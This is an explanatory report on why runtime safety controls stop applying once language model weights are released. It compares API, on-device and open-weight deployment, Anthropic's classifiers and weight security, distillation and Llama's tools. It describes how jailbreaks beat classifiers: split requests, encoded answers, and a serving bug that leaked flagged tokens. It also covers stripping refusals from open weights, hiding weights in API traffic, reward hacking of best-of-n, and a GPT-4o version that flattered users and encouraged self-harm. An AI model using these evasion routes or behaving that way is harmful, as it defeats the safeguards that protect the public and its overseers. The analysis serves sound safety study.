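# Why runtime safety controls fail once language model weights are released

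## Runtime safety controls and who runs them

A runtime safety control is a safeguard that acts while an AI model is answering a request and is built into the software around the model. Examples include the instructions that a chatbot company puts before every user's question and a second program that blocks dangerous answers before the user sees them. These controls work only if whoever runs the model also runs them. A company can easily ensure this when its chatbot runs on its own servers. But when anyone can download the model, anyone with a copy can run it without the controls.

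A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and the final weights hold whatever the model has learned, including grammar, chemistry and any habit of refusing certain requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, which has 116.8 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips and produced a 60.8 GiB file. The smaller gpt-oss-20b takes up 12.8 GiB, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

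Model weights do nothing by themselves. A program has to load them, split the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and then repeatedly use the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, pick one and add it to the text. Running a model to answer requests is called serving. Every control described below is either part of the serving software or a separate model that the software calls, and the weights file contains none of them.

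### One request through a serving system

A hypothetical service might run five controls on a user's question, but real services choose among them. Safety prompts and filters are routine, while guided decoding appears far more often in research papers than in product descriptions.

The serving software first adds a safety prompt, which contains instructions about safe behaviour, before the user's text. This requires no second model and no extra computation beyond processing the longer input. It works only because the model was trained to follow instructions in that position. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to resolve conflicting instructions by ranking system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. On its own servers, OpenAI can write the system message. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can write their own system message or leave it blank, so the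 ranking then favours their instructions.

The request next goes through an input filter. This is usually a classifier, a smaller model that outputs the probability that the request falls into a forbidden category, such as help with making weapons. If the probability is above a threshold set by the operator, the software returns a refusal and the main model never receives the request. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that the UK government published in February 2026, these filters are widespread and often effective, but they are weaker against attackers who tune their requests to get past them.

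Guided decoding changes the probabilities of the next tokens while the main model is writing, using a score that comes from outside the model. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) left the language model unchanged and trained a separate "prefix scorer", which reads an unfinished answer and estimates the average score the finished answer would get if the model continued alone. At each step, the software multiplies the model's probability for every candidate token by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the scorer's estimate for the answer with that token added and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the control. Tokens that tend to lead to low-scoring answers become less likely. In their experiments, the scorer was itself a language model, which they fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of data) from the same small Google model that it steered. It also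 worked on a base model that was not used to train it. Because the scorer is separate from the base model, a person who has only the base model's weights does not have the scorer.

Reranking waits until the model has finished. In its usual form, best-of-n, the software draws $n$ complete answers to the same request, a reward model scores each of them, and the user gets the winner:

$$y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y)$$

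Here $x$ is the request and $r$ is the score. The reward model is another learned model, typically trained on many pairs of answers and people's judgements of which was better. Best-of-n takes $n$ times the computation of generating one answer, and the user sees nothing until all $n$ answers are complete. Mudgal and colleagues reduced this burden by choosing among short blocks of text as the answer grew, which reached the same scores with up to ten times fewer candidates. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that, under mild conditions on the two models, well-tuned best-of-n uses its samples optimally if the goal is to win pairwise comparisons. They also noted that it remains open to reward hacking, where the winning answer is the one that best exploits the reward model's mistakes.

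Last, an output filter reads the answer, and the software withholds anything that scores above the threshold. In some services, the filter runs while the text is still appearing on the screen. An output filter can catch what an input filter missed, since an innocent-looking question may still produce a dangerous answer.

Operators can also monitor the model's internal computations or its written reasoning, log suspicious use, watermark generated text, or close an account. Mudgal and colleagues sort methods for steering a model into "generator improvement", which updates the weights, and "inference-time add-on", which leaves them unchanged. Because an add-on is separate from the weights, an operator can reconfigure it quickly without retraining the model, but people who download the weights do not receive it with them.

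### What a release contains, in one formula

Guided decoding and reranking look different, but both push a model towards answers that an outside score favours, and one formula describes what they are aiming at. Write $p(y|x)$ for the probability that the bare model gives answer $y$ to request $x$. An operator wants high scores without wrecking the model's fluency, so the operator looks for a new distribution $\pi$ that maximises

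$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $p$, and $b$ is the price of moving. Exactly one distribution achieves the maximum:

$$p^*(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/b\big)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $p^*$, the objective is $b\log Z(x) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = p^*$ because the KL divergence is then at its minimum of zero. A small $b$ makes the control strict, and as $b$ grows, $p^*$ approaches $p$.

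*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) adds safety to this formula by replacing the score with $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ measures helpfulness, $c$ is the harm estimated by a separate model, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm. ($\lambda$ plays a different role in Mudgal and colleagues' method.) The method computes $\lambda$ from a small set of sample requests so that average harm stays within a chosen limit. The trade-off between helpfulness and harm then depends on a single number in the operator's settings, and setting it to zero removes the safety term while everything else keeps working.

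Best-of-n comes close to $p^*$. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* 

Yang and colleagues showed that best-of-n maximises the same objective in the limit, a result restated in a 2025 paper. Token-by-token guidance is less exact. Computing the exact guided probability of the next token would mean averaging $\exp(r/b)$ over every possible continuation of the answer, which takes far too much computation. A prefix scorer instead estimates the average score and then takes the exponential, which gives a different quantity. Chittepu and colleagues therefore treat token-level guidance as a heuristic. In their tests, best-of-n gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the runtime methods, close to that of models with retrained weights.

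Releasing the weights gives downloaders a complete, working $p$. Whoever serves the model keeps the score $r$, the settings $b$ and $\lambda$, and the code that multiplies them together. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) represents a runtime method as an operation $\mathcal{T}$ that turns a base model $\pi$ into an aligned model $\mathcal{T}[\pi]$. Users of a hosted service get answers from $\mathcal{T}[\pi]$, while people who download the weights get $\pi$. Publishing the reward model with the weights would not change this, because downloaders would still choose the code that does the multiplication. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes the same point about safety filters. A technically competent person with the weights and architecture can write or edit the code that runs the model and leave the filters out.

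### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Some request draws a harmful answer from the bare model with probability 0.30. The operator uses best-of-4 with a perfect scorer, one that always ranks a harmless answer above a harmful one, and the four draws are independent. The user then sees a harmful answer only if all four are harmful:

$$0.30^4 = 0.0081 \approx 0.8\%$$

Guided decoding can reach the same figure. If harmful answers score −1, harmless ones score 0, and $b$ is 0.25, the formula multiplies the weight of harmful answers by $e^{-4}$, about 0.018, which lowers the log-odds of harm by 4. The odds fall from 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, to 0.0078, so the probability of harm is again about 0.8%.

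Suppose a weight holder, meaning anyone who has a usable copy of the weights and decides how it runs, loads the model and draws one plain sample. The probability of harm is 30%, even though this person has not attacked anything or bypassed any control. Drawing one plain sample is the simplest way to run a model. It takes a quarter of the generation work of best-of-4 and needs no scorer.

The 0.8% figure is too low because scorers make mistakes. Suppose the scorer mistakes one harmful answer in ten for a harmless one, and the software picks at random among the answers that pass. Best-of-4 then lets harm through about 4.6% of the time, and more draws cannot bring the rate below 4.1%. With a learned scorer, more draws can even make the results worse. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,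 with one reward model as the judge. As $n$ increased, the average score kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set favors answers that the scorer overrates. The experiment did not test safety, but this mechanism is not specific to arithmetic.

The example also holds only if 0.30 is the rate for this one request. If it is instead an average over many requests, and three in ten of them always draw a harmful answer, then best-of-4 sampling has only harmful answers to choose from on those requests, and the overall rate stays at 30%. Guided decoding has the same limit because it reweights answers the model could already give, so where $p$ puts no probability on a harmless answer, neither does $p^*$. The gap between the served model and the downloaded one may therefore be narrower in practice than 0.8% against 30%,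 and any gap that does exist depends entirely on the operator.

### Three kinds of deployment

Who chooses between 0.8% and 30% depends on where the weights are. In API-only deployment, the weights stay on the developer's or a partner company's servers, and users send requests and receive answers through an interface (the API). In sealed on-device deployment, the weights are on the user's phone or computer, but the vendor's operating system prevents the user from reading them or choosing the software that runs them. In open-weight deployment, anyone can download the weights.

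The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models with public weights, data and code. The list does not include a sealed model on a phone, an intermediate case in which the user physically has the weights but lacks the powers of a weight holder.

| | API-only | Sealed on-device | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | The developer writes, edits or removes it. Users can only add text after it. | The vendor writes it and can edit or remove it through a software update. | The weight holder writes, edits or omits it. The developer can recommend a text. |
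| Input filter | The developer or its hosting partner can retrain it, move the threshold or switch it off, for all users at once. | The vendor has the same powers, but a change reaches only devices that install the update. | The weight holder decides whether to run one. The developer can publish a better version, which nobody has to install. |
| Guided decoding | The developer holds the scorer and the sampling code, and can change or drop either. | The vendor ships both and can replace or remove both by update. | The weight holder picks the sampling code and can omit the scorer, which the developer may never have released. |
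| Reranking | The developer sets $n$ and picks the reward model. | The vendor sets both, within the limits of the device's memory and battery. | The weight holder sets $n$, and $n = 1$ means no reranking. |
| Output filter | The developer or its partner can change it or switch it off at any time. | The vendor can change or remove it by update. | The weight holder decides whether to run one. Deleting the filter's download page does not affect copies in use. |
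| Trained-in safeguard | The developer retrains the model and swaps it in for everyone. | The vendor retrains the model and ships new weights. | The weight holder can undo it by changing the weights. The developer can only offer a new version. |
| The model itself | The developer can stop serving it. | The vendor can replace or delete it on devices that take updates. | Nobody can withdraw the copies that exist. |

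The left-hand column lists what a closed developer can do through what *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) counts as its continuing relationship with its model. It can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. These controls hold only while the weights stay secret. Someone who stole a copy of a closed model would be in the same position as any other weight holder, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. The controls in the middle column likewise hold only while the seal is intact.

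Some companies also let API customers fine-tune a hosted model, which slightly complicates the table. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that these customers can override the model's trained-in safeguards through fine-tuning. The company still controls the filters around the model, however, and can cancel the customer's account.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that, for open weights, access rules cannot apply to a file that everyone can have, and controls on inputs and outputs cannot constrain a user who has direct access to the model. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned that developers and companies would in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products. It also called the accompanying document a "model card" instead of the "system card" it writes for its products,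 because other people would be building the systems.

A model can move between the columns, but only in one direction. The Chinese company Z.AI, which wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its GLM-5.3 model in steps in 2026. Selected security partners first tested it under controlled conditions. Z.AI then widened access and opened the API, and it released the weights once safety evaluations were complete. Until that last step, Z.AI could still have tightened a filter or called off the launch, but afterwards it could do neither for the copies that other people held.

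### Why nobody can recall a release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and users did not have to act because every request already went to OpenAI's servers. If testers had found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

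A weights file is self-contained data, and whoever holds a copy controls the program that reads it. The model can run on a computer with no internet connection, without requesting permission from the developer. If someone built a permission check into the serving code, a weight holder could use other code.

According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, Microsoft researchers released a model named WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and took it down a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, so it remained available after Microsoft deleted it.

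The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing a model from the large hosting sites as a significant barrier for casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look, but a weak one for motivated people, since copies survive on private disks and smaller sites. Fixes to released models also have limited reach. A company that fixes a hosted model does so for every user at once, but Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open-weight model works only where the people who build on the model choose to adopt it, and people who prefer the faulty version will not.

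Tse and colleagues mention early work on encrypting a model's parameters and holding the keys in the graphics chip, so that the model would run or accept changes only after an authorised decryption. Nobody has shown this working for a frontier model. If it did work, the result would resemble sealed on-device deployment more than an open release, because the user would hold the file but could not freely choose how it runs.

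### Leaving out a control and undoing a safeguard

People often say that the safeguards of open-weight models are easy to remove. That sentence runs together two claims with different evidence behind them.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without runtime controls. This takes no extra work, because the controls are absent until somebody installs them. The point is close to true by definition, and better filters or scorers do not weaken it. Casper and colleagues call external safeguards trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

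The other claim concerns trained-in safeguards, meaning safe behaviour, or missing dangerous knowledge, that results from training and is stored in the weights. These safeguards do come with the download. In the invented example, if the developer trains the model before release until a plain sample is harmful 2% of the time instead of 30%, a weight holder who runs it with no controls gets 2%. Getting back to 30% means changing the weights, which takes data, computing time and some skill. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* put the skill at about the level of a graduate course in machine learning, as of 2023. In experiments, undoing ordinary refusal training has mostly taken very little effort. But the effort can differ between training methods, and a developer can try to increase it, whereas a developer can't make a filter harder to leave out. Casper and colleagues expect that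 enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it burdensome.

Undoing a safeguard requires changing the weights, but this can happen without any intent to do harm. Tse and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safety training. A user can also get around a trained-in refusal without changing the weights, by finding a wording that the training did not cover. This works on hosted models too, but there the attempts pass through the company's filters and logs, while someone who holds the weights can keep trying new wordings without being monitored.

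Runtime controls can still be useful for open models. Most people who build on a downloaded model are not trying to cause harm, and a business with a customer-service chatbot has its own reasons to want a filter. Tse and colleagues recommend publishing guard models (ready-made input and output filters) alongside the weights. They concede that anyone can bypass these filters, but value them because they can prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated misuse and give other developers a starting point. All of these benefits depend on whoever holds the weights choosing to use the filters.

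Trained-in safeguards are also easier for some people to undo than for others. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups by skill and resources, from ordinary users who never modify weights up to organisations with means comparable to the developer's. They think the interaction between these groups matters most, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and upload the result for ordinary users to download and run as is. For those users, getting around a trained-in safeguard is then as easy as leaving out a runtime control. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which signal that someone has removed the refusals. Hugging Face took down one model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but many of the others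 stayed up. Because the count relies on tags, it does not show how thoroughly the removal worked in each case or how much harm the underlying models could have helped with.

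## Claude behind an API: classifiers the developer runs

Anthropic offers its Claude models only through an API, which makes them a good case for seeing how much runtime controls can achieve. Anthropic has also published detailed tests of its main filters, including the attacks that got through.

The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions its training taught it to refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on most dangerous questions in a field. It expects an amateur trying to make a chemical or biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a single answer would not help them much.

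### Training a filter from a written list

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained input and output filters from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, while forbidden content includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted content in the list, the filters refuse too many harmless questions about chemistry.

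The researchers turned the list into training data by having a model with no safety training write requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. They translated and paraphrased the results, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They added harmless questions from contractors and fine-tuned Claude models on the whole collection to tell harmful text from harmless text. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and repeat the process without changing the weights of the model the filters protect.

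The output classifier has a harder job than the input classifier, because it has to judge an answer that is still being written. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. In training, each complete answer of $T$ tokens had a label $y$, which was 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the researchers minimised

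$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})\big)$$

together with an ordinary next-token-prediction term that steadied the training. Here $t_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The penalty applies at every position, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening. As training went on, the researchers gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far. This matches how the filter works in use, since a reassuring later token cannot restart an answer that the software has already stopped.

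### What attackers managed

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by inviting 405 outsiders to break it, of whom about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. The researchers estimated that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six.

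The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for it to be offered as a product. Output classifiers also depend on the serving code to stop a flagged answer promptly. One attack appeared to succeed because a fault in that code let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

A second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. The researchers tested it with automated attacks instead of human testers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

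The 86% figure also measures Claude's trained-in safeguards. The researchers had kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training, so Claude's own refusals stopped about 14% of them. The results were similar when they replayed a sample of the human attackers' prompts. The success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% for the normal Claude model, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate was low even without safety training because many attackers had reworded their questions until they posed little danger. Someone running the same weights elsewhere would have only the refusals to get past, which did little against practised attackers in both tests.

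In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past the first question spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. No one got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a technique that Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The test was harder on the filters than normal service would be, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and an automatic grader showed attackers when an answer was good enough, which a real weapon-maker would have to find out in a laboratory.

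### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with attacks that beat the first system. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and others got Claude to answer in a code that looked innocent to a filter reading only the answer. Two such attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But the gap between those two scores suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced performance less.

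To address this, the researchers used an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. It roughly halved the rate of serious flaws but used 50% more computation than the old pair of filters. To reduce the computation, they put a less demanding classifier first and sent only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

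In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes internally as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training the probe raised a problem, because harmful and harmless answers often start the same way. If half the answers with a certain opening turn out harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% on an opening that contains nothing wrong. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens and gave each position $t$ in the answer the weight

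$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s} \exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score, higher meaning more harmful, and they set $\tau$ to 1. If the opening scores −5 and a later passage scores 3, the later passage counts about 3,000 times as much ($e^8$). The probe can then call the opening harmless without a penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer remains costly.

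Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. A serious flaw here means an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Added computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
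| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic puts the total extra computation at around 1%. The refusal figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious flaw in the system but no universal jailbreak.

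The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four serious flaws, so finding only one could be partly luck. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for a version of the two-stage system that lacked the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

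The probe works on Claude's internal computations, but like other runtime controls, it is separate from the weights. It is a small set of extra numbers that Anthropic's serving software applies to those computations. Another program could run the same weights without computing the probe's score.

### One model sold in two forms

By 2026, Anthropic was using runtime controls to make two products from one model. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also described their June predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the same underlying model.

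*Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and copying the model, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners. Flagged requests are not always refused. The service hands many biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who found the range of questions that triggered this sometimes comically broad. Anthropic conceded that it had tuned the safeguards to be stricter than ideal and that they sometimes caught harmless requests. The 0.05% refusal rate for the 2026 classifiers is therefore a poor guide to Fable 5, whose classifiers cover more subjects with more cautious settings.

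In the notation used earlier for a served model, Fable and Mythos are two operations $\mathcal{T}$ applied to one set of weights $\pi$. Anthropic can therefore give a trusted laboratory more freedom without training another model. But anyone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would also have the weights behind Mythos 5, without the safeguards that Anthropic's software adds to either.

### Repairs, logs and bans

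A developer that serves its own model can keep changing the controls after launch. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the company can often fix a weakness in its classifiers within one to ten days. The company has a language model write many variations on a reported jailbreak, then trains a new classifier on them. Training takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation takes one to two hours, but deploying the new classifier can add days.

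To test this, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attackers into two halves by date. Training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of prompts in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. The attacks all came from one programme, so later ones probably resembled earlier ones more than a new attacker's would. False alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

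With repairs like these, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. Even if that forecast is right, a patient attacker could wait for a day when one exists. The attacker would still face other obstacles, because Anthropic keeps records of what users do and runs slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations to find jailbreaks that the live filters missed. Mowshowitz noted that customers must accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5.

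Anthropic exempts certain organisations from the live classifiers after checking who they are, how they protect their systems and whether they have followed its rules. It still monitors them and can switch the classifiers back on.

Records also let Anthropic find misuse that no single message reveals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify dissidents and a network of fake dating apps. All of them used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, apart from one attempt to copy a more advanced model. The report includes only cases that Anthropic noticed, and the people behind them had been using Claude until they were detected.

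Updates can come within days of a launch. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and by 11 June it had revised the card's account of the first version of its safeguards on AI development. On 12 June, it suspended access to both models after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archive page for the card, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

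### Why filters need locked-up weights

The developer loses all of these powers if the weights get out. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard therefore covers both deployment, where the protections include the classifiers, and security, which protects the weights. The standard is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need it.

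Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reason for the pairing. A thief could run the model on other computers, beyond the reach of Anthropic's filters and monitoring, and question it without limit. The classifiers exist to prevent this kind of long, uninterrupted help. Anthropic's policy also requires tests showing that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. According to a footnote in the same document, these tests may be difficult or impossible to pass if the developer releases the model's weights, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily.

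Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Cloud partners that run Claude must have equivalent protections, since a copy on a partner's servers is as useful to a thief as one on Anthropic's.

A more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights are a very large file, so a slow connection gives security staff time to notice a theft. A file the size of gpt-oss-120b would take about 18 hours to copy at a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, and about 75 days at ten kilobytes a second. Anthropic expects its limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for someone who had broken into many of its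 other systems.

The limits cannot be as low as a security team might like, because the service has to send out answers. Ten million answers a day, at five kilobytes each, come to 50 gigabytes, about three quarters of the size of that file. A thief could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic if they could pass them off as ordinary answers.

Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop most attackers from stealing the weights, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It did not design it to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, roughly ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

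Anthropic justified leaving out the strongest attackers by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That argument covers what a state could do with the stolen model itself, but a state or a disloyal employee could also pass the weights on to someone weaker. Anthropic considered the risk that a thief would make a version without safeguards widely available, but judged it unlikely, partly because the thief would have to do so without Anthropic finding out and shutting the copy down. That seems too confident, given that copies of WizardLM 2 remained available after Microsoft tried to withdraw it. Preventing the theft is a much stronger protection than trying to remove copies afterwards.

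### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but anyone who can buy API access can collect a model's answers too.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this on an industrial scale. By its count, they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They mainly targeted skills such as reasoning, programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved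 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a similar accusation against operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one exchange per account every 100 seconds, day and night.

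Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, backed the accusations in a joint 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their AI development. It states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If so, Fable 5's classifiers did not prevent the copying, even though distillation was one of the things they screened for.

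Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of Chinese AI company SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute. Tian replied that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. This is a fair point about distillation, which Anthropic also calls legitimate in general, but it does not answer the charge about fake accounts. How much the copied answers contributed to the Chinese models is harder to establish. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry.

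A distilled model, unlike a stolen one, learns from Claude only through what the API sends out. If an output filter withholds an answer about nerve agents, a rival cannot train on that answer. Filters on the original can therefore limit what a copy learns directly, although the copy may already have the same facts from its own earlier training, and better general reasoning could help it use them. The rival receives only text, not the filters, which run on Anthropic's servers. A copy may learn some of Claude's refusals if the training data includes them, but a developer who wants a more compliant model can delete those examples.

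Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger grows if their developers then publish the weights. It has a commercial interest in this argument, and its February disclosure includes no safety tests of the copies. Still, the claim about filters follows from how distillation works. The company that trained a copy controls whether it refuses dangerous requests and whether anyone filters its answers, until it releases the weights and that control passes to whoever downloads them.

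Anthropic's defences against copying are mostly runtime controls as well. The company looks for repetitive requests spread over many accounts, checks new customers more carefully and shares what it learns with other companies. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, so that they are less useful as training data. Banning accounts has had limited success, because companies that resell access to Claude replace each banned account with a new one. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

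A rival can also buy conversations that other people have had with Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considered this harder to stop than direct copying. The requests may have come from ordinary customers, in which case Anthropic had no reason to block them, and Anthropic's logs do not record the sale.

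## Llama: safety tools published beside the weights

Meta has let the public download its Llama language models since Llama 2 in 2023, so it cannot filter every copy's output as Anthropic does for Claude. Instead, it publishes filters alongside the weights and asks deployers, the companies and individuals who build services on someone else's model, to run them.

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), written for Llama 3.1, divides safety work into two levels. Model-level safety covers the training data and the training process, and its results are in the weights that everyone downloads. System-level safety covers the product around the model, including any input and output filters, and the deployer makes the decisions at this level. Meta said this approach "puts the developer in the driver seat". Llama 3.1 came with default safety settings, which deployers could change.

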